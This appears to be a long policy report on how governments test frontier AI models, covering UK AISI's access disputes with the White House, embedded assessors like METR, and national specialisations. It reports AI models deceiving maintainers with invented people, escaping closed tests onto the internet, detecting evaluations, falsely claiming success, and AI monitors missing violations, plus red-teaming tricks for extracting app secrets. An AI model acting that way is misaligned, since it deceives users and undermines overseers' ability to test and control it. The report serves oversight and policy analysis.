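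Hosting developers therefore gives a government the option of access to their models. The American government has used that option to obtain unreleased models, some with their safeguards removed, and China's approval system would let the Chinese government do the same. But a government must also decide to pay testers, give them a stable leader and listen to them. By late 2026 the United States had not done all this for its civilian centre, though the cost would have been trivial relative to the federal budget.

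The public evidence counts against the idea that leverage over developers produces competent testers, but that evidence may be incomplete. The NSA and a Chinese security ministry may each have a large, skilled team. If so, the host states chose to build their capacity in secret, and comparing public institutes makes Britain look further ahead than it is. Staff numbers, a list of the models tested and a few old results would help outsiders judge, and both governments could publish these without revealing how to build a weapon.

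## Whether goodwill or legal power secures access to models

Britain's testers publish more about American models than the American centre does, but no British law requires developers to give them access. Their access lasts only as long as the companies are willing and the American government doesn't object. The best available test of whether goodwill is enough came in September 2026, when the American government objected and Britain had no access to at least one of the world's most capable models for several weeks.

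### Early trouble with the voluntary promises

Voluntary access had already failed once. By May 2024, six months after the Bletchley summit, Politico had reported that UK AISI couldn't get some developers' models before release. Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs* reports that the House of Commons science committee was worried and asked the government to list the models the institute had tested and those it had failed to obtain, and to name any developer that had refused. Computer Weekly asked the responsible department whether the institute had tested every model the companies had agreed to provide, and got no reply.

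The US government had no known part in those failures. The companies had made an unenforceable promise, and some apparently didn't keep it. In February 2024, the British government wrote that voluntary measures would probably be "incommensurate to the risk" from the most advanced models. It said it would consider binding rules but hasn't passed any.

Access then improved greatly without a law. By September 2025, Anthropic was giving government researchers access to models at several stages of development, to versions it didn't offer the public, and to internal security information (Ticong, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, 2026). The researchers tried to get around early safeguards, and Anthropic changed its defences in response to what they found. CEPA reports that UK AISI was the only non-American body allowed to judge the safety of Claude Mythos Preview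 in April 2026. In June, a minister told the House of Lords that UK AISI was among the very few organisations that had examined Mythos and Fable before release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

### September and October 2026

On 1 September, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 for general use and Claude Mythos 5.1 for approved American organisations. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards. About a week later, the Financial Times reported that UK AISI had not tested Mythos 5.1 before launch, although comparable American bodies had. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that this was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute.

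Anthropic didn't explain the decision. Its launch announcement said only that it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad. A Cabinet Office spokesperson pointed out that UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release that same week, on 3 September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

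The institute would have been a good judge of Mythos 5.1 because it had seen the previous version misbehave. In the cyber tests it disclosed in August, it recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, and 17 of those actions involved Mythos 5. In one run, an agent tried to slip harmful code into a real open-source project and invented people who urged the maintainer to accept it. Anthropic later reported that Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30 per cent of its simulations, compared with roughly 80 per cent for Mythos 5. Without access to Mythos 5.1, British officials couldn't check that improvement themselves.

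That incident might also be why Anthropic held the model back. Ticong reports that the company paused some outside cyber evaluations afterwards, and it could reasonably have hesitated to send a stronger model to the same laboratory. But neither side has given this explanation. Concern about safety during testing also would not easily explain why Anthropic singled out Britain, since the company's own review found four incidents in which Claude models had reached the open internet from tests that were supposed to be closed.

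Politico provided a better explanation on 24 September, when it reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the American government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). On 22 September, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) counted the Claude Opus 5.5 launch as Anthropic's second refusal in a month. OpenAI declined to comment, so it is unclear whether it withheld its two models from UK AISI.

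The White House's official reason was that it wanted to protect American computer systems before partners received the models (Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026)). A senior official told Politico that the developers were American companies and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out".

Such a policy is hard to reconcile with the British test of Astra three weeks earlier, unless American agencies had already finished with that model. The policy as described only makes Britain wait until those agencies have finished. But developers now launch models within weeks of each other, so a tester who has to go second may not start until the model is on sale.

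The Trump administration reversed the decision in October. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that American developers could again give UK AISI early access to their models, and Reuters relayed the story in The Straits Times (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). The change covered Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Butcher, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, 2026).

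Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the interruption lasted 17 days, which matches the time between the Politico and Telegraph stories. It lasted 40 days if counted from the launch of Mythos 5.1. The White House probably made its request before anyone reported it, since both Butcher and Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026) treat the request as the cause of Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1. No public document gives the date of the request.

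Access resumed in practice. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November, and in December UK AISI published results from a pre-release version in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). When the institute tested whether the model behaved as intended, the model considered that it might be in such a test in 96 per cent of cases. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than in ordinary use, so its good behaviour in these tests was hard to interpret, even with early access.

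### Why access came back

The Telegraph credited private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. Butcher and Kommersant repeat this, but both got it from the Telegraph, so the only source is one newspaper's account of private conversations. Nobody has published what Narayan said or whether he offered anything in return. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic didn't immediately answer Reuters' questions.

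Lobbying may not have been the only cause. Trump's new AI taskforce had said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents, which suggests that the administration was becoming more open to safety measures in general. American agencies may also have finished reviewing the September models, which was the condition the White House had set.

Some observers concluded that Britain has access only when Washington permits it. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute wrote that any British strategy relying on UK AISI for more than two years was "unserious", because the United States increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. The events mostly support his view. The White House only had to make a request, without using an order or licence, and Anthropic seems to have complied. The company's executives had good reason to take the request seriously, because the Commerce Department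 had forced its newest models offline three months earlier.

Others could point out that access returned within weeks because the testing was useful. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, said that UK AISI had more overall capacity than its American counterpart and called its exclusion a "worrying precedent". If he is right, the United States also lost something by shutting out the British, whose findings had already improved the safeguards on models that Americans use.

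UK AISI's usefulness can't explain the timing, though. It was as good at testing in September, when it lost access, as in August or October, but the White House's position had changed. The institute's skill does help explain why it had early access in the first place. Canada is also a close American ally, but its institute has no confirmed early access. UK AISI's good results also gave Narayan evidence to use in arguments. Evidence that Anthropic or OpenAI had asked the White House to restore the institute's access would greatly strengthen the explanation based on usefulness, but none is public.

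The host state's permission looks necessary, and the institute's usefulness probably makes both the host and the companies more willing to cooperate. In September The Next Web wrote that the Mythos 5.1 decision would look like an exception if Anthropic's next frontier model reached UK AISI before release. That model, Mythos 5.2, did. But the White House can make the same request at the next launch, and it could attach conditions unrelated to AI safety. Preston Byrne, an American lawyer, suggested in September that Britain might get software sooner if it regulated online speech less. He wasn't speaking for the government, but if a US official said the same, a British minister who depends on Washington's permission would have to take it seriously.

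### The European Union's law and the Mythos models

The European Union has the legal power that Britain lacks, and the Commission has been able to use it since August 2026. If law worked better than goodwill, European officials should have had better access to models than British officials that autumn.

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, began testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 in September after months of talks with the company, The Next Web reports. UK AISI had tested the model before its launch about three months earlier. By September, Mythos 5.1 had already replaced Mythos 5. ENISA still had no access to the newer model, and it isn't publicly known whether Anthropic had refused a request or ENISA hadn't made one.

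This is weak evidence about the law, because ENISA doesn't enforce the AI Act and had to negotiate, much as the British did in 2023. The Commission's own enforcement record is too short to conclude much from. There is no publicly confirmed case in which it has used its new powers to obtain a frontier model, fined a developer under them or had a formal demand refused. It has had the power to fine for only four months and may sensibly prefer to start with letters and meetings.

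A law based on sales may miss the models that officials most want to test, because developers are most likely to restrict a release when a model is dangerous. Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so it could argue that the model had never reached the European market and that the Commission had no right to see it.

The Commission could reply that Fable 5.1 has the same underlying model. If Anthropic sells Fable 5.1 in Europe, the Commission could ask for that model and for a version with fewer safeguards. It is unknown whether a court would agree. Even if it did, European testers would get the model only after launch, but they could examine capabilities that the public version hides.

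An American ban would be harder to overcome. If the European Commission demanded a model while an export order like the one in June forbade Anthropic to share it with foreigners, the company would face a large European fine for refusing and criminal penalties in the United States for complying. It would almost certainly obey the United States, which could prosecute its executives.

### Outside assessors inside the companies

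METR, a Berkeley nonprofit, has deeper access to Anthropic than any government outside the United States is publicly known to have, even though it has no legal power, cannot shut the company out of a market and has no intelligence service supporting it.

On 9 September, amid reports that the UK had missed the chance to review Mythos 5.1, Anthropic promised "wide-ranging access" to the institute that had reviewed OpenAI's security incidents (Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026)). That description fits METR, which had investigated the attack on Hugging Face. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that six METR staff had access much like an employee's. The company compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

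METR quickly used this access. In November it published an estimate, based on internal data, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It also said the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration. A tester with only the finished model could not have found this, because the evidence was in how the company worked.

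OpenAI announced similar arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in mid-November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays. Apollo Research started in London, so an assessor's foreign origins don't rule out this kind of access.

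Goodwill can secure a great deal of access, at least for organisations that a company trusts and that have no power to punish it. A developer preparing to sell shares or calm its critics benefits from a credible outside opinion. A regulator can offer the same opinion but might also fine the company for what it finds, so the company has a reason to show it less.

METR has less power than the comparison with bank examiners suggests, however. Bank examiners work for a regulator that can order a bank to change its behaviour, and a bank can't refuse them access, whereas METR needs Anthropic's consent. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. That may be a good reason, but readers have to trust METR on the conclusion and Anthropic on the redactions. A public body with legal powers could at least see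 such evidence in confidence and act on it.

### The case for a British law

The interruption strengthened an old argument for compulsory testing. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, wrote in September that an institute that depends on companies volunteering "has no teeth", and that governments should make independent testing compulsory. On 22 September a Commons committee announced that it was inviting Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to give evidence. One possible question was whether the law should require pre-release testing (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026)).

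The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026) on 18 November. The report lists ten gaps in Britain's rules on AI safety, the second of which is the lack of statutory powers for access to models. The MPs praise UK AISI's work but argue that voluntary cooperation can't guarantee early access to new models, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. They want a government that answers to Parliament to decide what risk is acceptable.

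Besides access, they call for independent checks on companies' safety claims, evidence of safety before release and a power to stop deployment. These measures depend on one another. If the institute could demand a model but nobody could delay its launch, a developer might hand the model over the evening before release and still comply with the law.

The obvious objection is that a British law can't readily bind a foreign company that hasn't released its model. The committee acknowledges that most leading developers are headquartered in the United States or China, beyond Britain's jurisdiction. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a developer could respond by launching late in Britain, which has less than a sixth of the EU's population. Such a condition wouldn't have applied to Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic wasn't offering to British customers.

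A law would have more effect on companies with a substantial presence in the country. Parliament could impose duties directly on Google DeepMind's managers and staff in London. DeepMind's rivals would face much weaker duties, and Google could move some of its work to California. A law could also reduce what companies now give freely. Anthropic has given British testers access to early safeguards, unusual versions of its models and data from its classifiers. A company that resented a legal demand might supply only the model, although a well-drafted law could require some of this material too.

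The objection is strongest against a law meant to prevent another September 2026, because no British statute can oblige an American company to defy its own government. It is weaker against a law meant to prevent failures like those of 2024, when companies seem to have broken their promises without any pressure from Washington. A duty backed by fines would make breaking such promises more expensive, especially for a developer that wants British government contracts or has staff in London. It would also give people at a willing company a reason to share that they could cite to reluctant colleagues.

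British ministers haven't committed to making access to models a legal requirement. Narayan (2026) wrote to the committee on 23 September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". According to Butcher, the changes to a cybersecurity bill that Narayan planned to announce on 12 October would require operators of critical infrastructure to report AI-related breaches. That requirement would not itself give testers access to models.

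The committee also wants an international convention on AI safety, and has asked for evidence on how Britain could pursue one in 2027, when it chairs the G20 group of large economies. A convention could bind governments as well as companies, so it could in principle stop a host state from cutting off an ally's testers. For that to work, the United States would have to sign it, and its president has said that "globalist" organisations should stay out of the development of American models.

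## Whether capacity outlasts the leaders who created it

Britain's testers rely on American companies and Washington for access to models, and on the prime minister of the day for money and staff. Rishi Sunak created their institute in 2023 and lost office in July 2024. Britain's capacity to test frontier AI then grew under two Labour prime ministers, the second of whom came to office with little apparent interest in AI. This suggests that the capacity did not depend on Sunak's interest.

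### Growth under Starmer

Since mid-2024, UK AISI's technical staff has roughly tripled and its annual budget has risen by about a third, well ahead of inflation.

In August 2024, Keir Starmer's government shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects that the Conservatives had announced, including a supercomputer in Edinburgh that it revived a year later. These decisions show that ministers could also have cut the institute, despite the 2023 promise to fund it until 2030, but they decided not to.

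Starmer's government may have kept the institute because it shared some of Sunak's worries. After renaming the institute in 2025, Kyle told Parliament in *Letter AI Security Institute* that dangers might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. Starmer also made Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, his adviser on AI. The institute's survival under Starmer is therefore weak evidence that such an institute can last without a leader who worries about AI.

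Many of the people who worked on AI under Sunak also stayed or came back. Matt Clifford wrote Starmer's AI plan, published in January 2025, which recommended continued support for the institute's research. Ollie Ilott now leads Andy Burnham's AI Taskforce, and Henry de Zoete, Sunak's former AI adviser, is one of the institute's two directors. Britain has replaced its prime minister twice since 2024 but has kept much of the group that built the institute, so nobody knows how well the institute would do without them.

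The institute has lost several of its technical leaders. According to the Cabinet Office, Leung gave up her full-time posts at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons. She took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University alongside her new advisory roles. However, the institute's December results on Claude Mythos 5.2 suggest that its technical skill no longer depends on a few senior researchers.

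### The bill that Labour promised

Labour's 2024 manifesto went further than Sunak had by promising "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie urged the new prime minister to honour that promise. In November 2024 Kyle said that a bill would come within a year. The bill would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, with more independence from ministers.

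By December 2026 the government had not introduced the bill. According to Hansard, a minister who was asked in the Commons whether voluntary commitments were enough pointed to existing rules on AI "at the point of use" and to new powers over chatbots. In autumn 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he wouldn't "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports his reasons, which were that Britain lacks the power and data centres to build superintelligence and that its copyright law already makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. A lawyer told Breese that Narayan was overstating the law, because owners can bring a civil suit against a developer who trains on their unlicensed material, but the law doesn't forbid the training.

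Narayan also overlooks the purpose of the promised bill. British companies aren't building the models that worry the institute, and British copyright law doesn't oblige an American company to let anyone test its models. Ministers probably had other reasons for delay. They wanted American investment, and from January 2025 they were dealing with a president who objected to foreign rules for American technology companies.

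Without the bill, the institute has no legal protection, and a minister could merge or close it by an administrative decision.

### Burnham's change of mind

Starmer resigned on 22 June 2026 and Burnham took over in July. Manthorpe, in *Andy Burnham's AI Question*, reported shortly beforehand that Burnham's team did not see AI as a priority in itself, but wanted it to improve public services and spread growth outside London. Chatham House, in *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026), also expected him to be less vocal on technology than Starmer.

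This wasn't necessarily bad for the institute. Manthorpe's sources also said the incoming team felt the government was already getting a lot right on AI. UK AISI costs the state very little, so a prime minister with other priorities had little to gain from cutting it. The incoming team also wanted to depend less on the United States. At a July hearing, published as the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), the chair, Liam Byrne, cited a report that Burnham's advisers were worried about a "US-centric" approach to AI. A British team that could examine American models fitted that concern.

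Events then forced Burnham to address the subject. In September the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked him in the Commons about the report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. Burnham acknowledged "risks to national security", according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. By 23 September he had an AI Taskforce. That day his government announced that Leung would step down as his full-time adviser on AI, and the next day news broke that the White House had asked companies to hold back models from Britain. At his party's conference he promised to put AI "centre stage" when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. In October the Treasury promised the institute another £120 million.

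In late November a cyberattack took services at Britain's work and pensions ministry offline. Burnham said there was evidence that the attackers had used AI. He told MPs it was "unbelievable" how quickly AI had grown as an issue since July.

### The letter of 29 November

The institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, set out their view of the danger in a four-page letter to Burnham dated 29 November. He had it published the next day, when he appeared before the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions prime ministers. The letter was mainly about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human involvement. The directors wrote that this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). They were "highly uncertain"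 but believed that AI's abilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control them. They found "no reliable evidence" that today's safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

Some of their evidence came from the companies. According to a summary on a German blog, ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), OpenAI reported that each of its researchers now directs almost six eight-hour days of work by AI agents per working day, up from half a day at the start of the year. About 30,000 agents work at once on Anthropic's internal platform. Its automated monitor flagged about 100,000 transcripts, and people read about 50 of them.

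The institute's own tests were another reason for concern. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra recognised that it was being tested in 85 per cent of runs, even though the testers had tried to disguise the tests. Companies increasingly use AI to monitor other models, and the letter also reported that Astra missed 19 per cent of known violations in this role. It missed 51 per cent when it could also read the other model's written reasoning, perhaps because the reasoning made the violations look justified.

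The directors said that AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks is improving at an increasing rate. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the institute once estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, the institute had lowered that estimate to under five months, and the strongest models since then have improved even faster.

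The figures from OpenAI and Anthropic are the companies' own, and a firm that wants to impress investors has reason to publish high figures. The test results are harder to dismiss. OpenAI had released Astra only in mid-November, so more than two years after Sunak left office, the institute was still getting results on a leading model almost as soon as it came out.

According to ai-monitor, the directors also warned that companies use their strongest models internally for months before any government tester sees them. If a model's most dangerous use is helping to build its successor, testing it a few weeks before release is too late. Britain's voluntary agreements, which have mostly covered the period just before launch, would then need to cover a much earlier stage.

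### Whether ministers acted on the findings

A government can keep a testing body for years and ignore its results. In the UK, though, ministers wrote to business leaders within days of the Mythos evaluation in April 2026, and the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, used the result in her diplomacy. In Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026), she said many countries wanted to learn from the institute's work.

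Burnham's response to the November letter was broader. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and a plan for a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at the G20. The institute will draft international standards for discussion. The Budget had put £500 million towards cyber defences, testing frontier AI, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. That sum may include the £120 million promised in October, but it is not the institute's budget.

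The letter probably didn't cause all of this, because Burnham had made his G20 promise two months earlier and was also reacting to the attack on the pensions ministry. It gave him evidence for a course he had already chosen. He read out the directors' phrase "highly uncertain" to MPs, but he was firmer in his own published statement: "the world is approaching a dangerous tipping point".

None of these measures requires developers to do anything. Burnham asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with evaluations, so access is as voluntary as it was in 2023. His government is also passing a cybersecurity bill that would make essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours. Even after the attack on the pensions ministry, the government promised only to review whether the bill should cover government services. *What can Andy Burnham actually do about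 AI risks?* (Barker, 2026) suggests that events may force Burnham to act before the G20 summit in November 2027, and Burnham accepted that the world couldn't wait that long.

Ministers have acted on the institute's findings through advice, money and diplomacy, but have so far avoided measures that would compel American companies. The institute also has some reason to be cautious, because it needs those companies' models. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes it as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grow.

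The institute has been less attentive to Parliament than to Downing Street. On 7 September the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to de Zoete that a July request to meet had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. The delay may be because both the prime minister and the director changed in that time. But the institute has no statutory basis, so it will need support in Parliament if a future prime minister turns against it.

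### What kept the institute going

Cavanaugh and Singer (2026), in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*, credit both Conservative and Labour governments with building Britain's capacity. Support from both parties probably mattered most in 2024, when a new government was looking for things to cut. Labour had campaigned for stricter rules on AI, so closing the institute, the main body that understood frontier models, would have been inconsistent with its campaign. Two years later, Davey attacked Burnham because the institute had tested too little.

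The institute's famous results can't explain why Starmer kept it, because the Mythos evaluation came near the end of his time in office. They better explain Burnham's support. By the time he needed advice on AI, the institute could give him findings that no other part of the civilian government could have produced.

The companies' cooperation helped throughout. They had more to fear from the bill than from the tests, so ministers could fund the institute without a fight but could expect one if they introduced the bill. The new emphasis on security probably also helped. Multi-year funding let the institute plan and hire, but only because each government chose to honour the commitment.

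The American testing centre also outlasted the administration that founded it, and it kept its budget and its access to models. But it has had no stable leadership in 2026 and publishes less than it used to.

The British and American testing bodies both survived a change of leader. Both had a security mission and companies willing to work with them, which may be enough to keep a testing body open. Those shared conditions don't explain why the British body grew while the American one struggled, but Britain also had several times as much money, and many of the same officials ran its AI policy for three years.

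Founding the institute within a few months probably required Sunak's personal involvement. To keep it running, his successors only had to renew a small budget and leave capable people in charge, which even a prime minister with other priorities could do. Turning its findings into policy required much closer attention, which Burnham gave only after a public row over access and a serious cyberattack.

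No British prime minister has yet wanted to close the institute. The next general election is due by August 2029, and the winner could close the institute without a vote in Parliament.

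## How states without frontier developers specialise

Most governments have a much smaller testing team than UK AISI, and some have only a handful of engineers. A team of ten can't keep up with cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, manipulation and the strength of safeguards all at once, because two people on each subject would lag behind a full team at UK AISI. If all ten worked on one subject that the larger institutes neglect, they might become the best in the world at it within a few years.

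The argument for specialising resembles the economic case for trade. Britain could test chatbots in Khmer, the main language of Cambodia, but it would have to find Khmer speakers and take engineers off its cyber tests. Singapore can do the same work more easily and offer the results in exchange for British findings on cyberattacks. The Australian blog hey.paris makes this case for its own country, arguing that international cooperation requires something to offer, not just "a willingness to participate".

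The exchange works only if the larger institutes want the results and can't easily produce them. An institute that publishes another general guide to responsible AI has little to offer them.

An institute can specialise in a kind of work as well as in a kind of risk. IAPS divides the early institutes' work into research, standards and cooperation with other governments and industry. Canada has concentrated on research and Japan on standards, while Singapore, South Korea and France all test different things.

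### Singapore: Asian languages and finished products

Singapore has four official languages, and its neighbours speak many more. Its companies mostly build their services on models from abroad. The government has therefore specialised in testing how AI behaves in Asian languages and in finished products, such as a bank's chatbot. Singapore's AI safety institute is part of a university, but the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, runs much of the testing.

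A well-tested model can still misbehave once a company has added its own instructions, documents and tools. The head of AIDX, a Singaporean testing firm, makes this point to Jung Hyun-jung (2026), in *[AI 세이프가드] ② AI도 출시 전 '안전검사'…AIDX가 키우는 싱가포르 제3자 검증 생태계*. He sells tests of these finished products, but he is right that a developer can't check every service that other companies build on its model. Testing products also suits a state with little leverage over developers, because a bank in Singapore or Bangkok can let testers examine its AI service without asking OpenAI.

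The best example of Singapore's work is a red-teaming contest held in January 2026. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes more than 80 participants from 14 Asian countries, who tried to extract secret data from simulated apps. They had seven challenges of varying difficulty, in English and regional languages, and won points for each secret they obtained. Simple tricks often worked on weakly protected apps, such as proposing a game in which each player reveals a secret or claiming to be the app's owner. A prompt that failed once could work when repeated.

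Apps also tended to leak data faster in languages their builders hadn't tuned them for. In IMDA's main example, a participant needed 1.09 hours and 58 techniques to get the secret out of an app in English. In Khmer, the app revealed it when first asked whether it knew any special words.

That contrast is striking, but it comes from one participant and one app. GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* (2026) gives another example, in which an app refused an English request for hints about its "beloved expression" but revealed its password to someone who asked in Khmer to learn the word that solves the level. The requests differed, so the second might have worked in English too. Singapore and eight partners jointly tested AI agents and found a much smaller gap. The AI Security Institute reports that safeguards were only marginally stronger in English, where agents passed about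 40 per cent of the time. So the weakness in other languages is probably real, but the contest results don't measure how large it is.

Singapore also tests products that companies already use. Kasikornbank, a large Thai bank, submitted a chatbot that explains insurance and other benefits to its staff. Testers questioned it in Thai, Thai written in Roman letters, English, and a mixture of English and Thai. GovInsider reports that when they asked about the stock market in Thai, the chatbot named particular shares in a way that staff could have taken as investment advice. This flaw is far less serious than helping someone make a biological weapon, but a bank would want to know about it, and foreign institutes were unlikely to find it.

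In October 2026 IMDA turned some of this experience into a kit that companies can use to test their own AI agents. The kit checks which tools an agent used, what data it looked at and what it decided, according to *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (Chee, 2026).

### Japan: guides and standards

As G7 chair in 2023, Japan started the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers. Digital Watch's *Are AI safety institutes shaping the future of trustworthy AI?* describes Japan's AI safety institute as a hub for industry, universities and government that studies evaluation methods and develops standards.

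Many of its members work there part-time and keep their jobs in industry. They know what a company can realistically check before launching a product, which helps them write guidance. This arrangement works less well for testing unreleased models, since a developer would hesitate to show one to people who work for its competitors or customers.

The institute's best-known output is a guide to evaluating AI safety, first published in September 2024. It lists ten things to check in a system built on a language model, including toxic output, misinformation, fairness, privacy, security, robustness and data quality, and explains the risk and gives example tests for each. A companion guide explains how companies can run a red-teaming exercise, from planning the attack to fixing the flaws it reveals. Japanese officials also compared their guidelines for business with the American NIST's framework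 for managing AI risks, so that a company following one can see what the other would add.

A guide contains no findings, so its value depends on whether companies use it to find faults they would otherwise have missed. The institute's director, Akiko Murakami, told a Stanford symposium in 2024 that AI changes too fast for ordinary performance targets and that her institute needed "alternative metrics". That is reasonable, but without such metrics outsiders can't tell whether the speciality is working. The institute could start by counting the companies that run the recommended tests and the faults they fix as a result.

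### South Korea: domestic models and a domestic law

South Korea has more AI developers than most countries outside the United States and China, although their models trail the frontier. Its AI safety institute is part of ETRI, a state research institute under the science ministry. Unlike UK AISI, it is backed by a statute, the AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026. The act's strictest safety duties apply to models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations, which is ten times the EU's threshold and more than Korean developers were using when the act took effect. For now, the institute therefore relies more on Korean companies' cooperation than on those duties when it works with them.

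Local developers are useful to testers even if their models are behind the frontier. A Korean company can give testers a model's weights, remove its safeguards and explain its training, which American companies seldom do for foreign governments. The testers can practise on that model and use the same methods if they later get access to a better one, but they won't learn to recognise dangerous abilities that the local model lacks.

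The institute tested 42 Korean and foreign models between January 2025 and April 2026 (Lee Na-yeon, 2026, *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로*). It published the models' names and the subjects of the tests but no detailed results, so outsiders could not judge the work. The exception was Kanana, made by Kakao, the company behind Korea's main messaging app. The institute examined it with a telecommunications standards body in the country's first published safety evaluation. The science ministry reported that Kanana was safer than Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral 0.3, two foreign models of similar size. Both were more than a year old by then, so the comparison is little evidence of how Kanana compares with frontier models.

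People in the industry told Lee that the institute was probably reluctant to reveal how far Korean models lagged behind foreign ones. The ministry that oversees the institute has an obvious conflict of interest, because it also runs a programme to build Korean models. In June 2026 the institute began to publish more, starting with detailed results from a joint test with Singapore on whether AI agents leak data. That report still identified the models only as A, B and C. The director, Kim Myung-joo, promised to publish as much of future evaluations as possible unless the company concerned refuses.

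More ambitiously, Kim would also like Korea to inspect the best American and Chinese models, since the two countries are unlikely to let each other do so and a third might have to. He admits that this is still only a hope and that Korea would first need better frontier technology and testing skills (Kim Dong-won, 2026, *AI 위험 검증하는 나라로…韓, '제3자 평가국' 노린다*). Korea would also have to persuade Beijing that it is neutral despite hosting American troops. Singapore may have a better claim, since Google and Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation, both supported its red-teaming contest.

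### Canada: grants to universities

Canada's strength is its academic researchers, so its institute pays many of them to study AI safety. Some propose their own projects through CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, while others work on projects that the government directs with help from the National Research Council.

In late 2025, for example, CIFAR set up a two-year research network of computer scientists and lawyers to develop tools that help courts deal with AI-generated evidence. It aims to make the tools usable by judges and by people without expensive lawyers, but has no major results yet. If the tools work, Canadian courts will benefit, but the project won't teach the Canadian government how to test unreleased frontier models.

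Research grants also give Canada little to exchange. Academics publish their results, so Britain can read Canadian papers without offering anything in return. But grants may keep researchers in Montreal and Toronto who would otherwise leave, and Canada would need them if it later built a testing team. A government that expects to start testing in five years could sensibly begin with grants. It would still need to hire testers, and Canada's plans put much more emphasis on research than on hiring them.

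### France: laboratories that already existed

France's national testing laboratory, LNE, checks products such as medical devices and had evaluated language software and robots long before ChatGPT. In 2024, before the government created INESIA, France planned an AI evaluation centre run by LNE and the computing institute Inria. CFG lists the centre's tasks as developing new tests, providing the equipment to run them and holding regular evaluation campaigns.

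The clearest example of France's advantage is the replica road tunnel that INESIA's members used in their first published tests. Few AI institutes could obtain one with working controls, but a government with old technical agencies can borrow one. The models falsely claimed success. Checking the tunnel's fans makes this obvious, but someone testing only written answers could have missed it.

LNE was not among the bodies named in that work, although it probably has the most experience of repeating a measurement until the result is reliable. France could also practise on Mistral's models, as Korea does on Kakao's, but it isn't publicly known whether INESIA tests them before release. Like Korea, France would have to judge a company that its government wants to succeed.

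### Australia, India and Kenya

Australia announced its institute in November 2025 and planned to open it in early 2026. The government was already advertising jobs when hey.paris wrote about the plan, so the institute is probably operating on at least a small scale. The advertisements covered chemical, biological and nuclear misuse, cyberattacks, loss of control, influence operations and other broad risks from general-purpose AI. That is nearly the whole of UK AISI's programme, on a small fraction of its budget. The blog suggests the narrower task of testing how imported models handle Australian conditions such as Indigenous names, regional accents and local rules.

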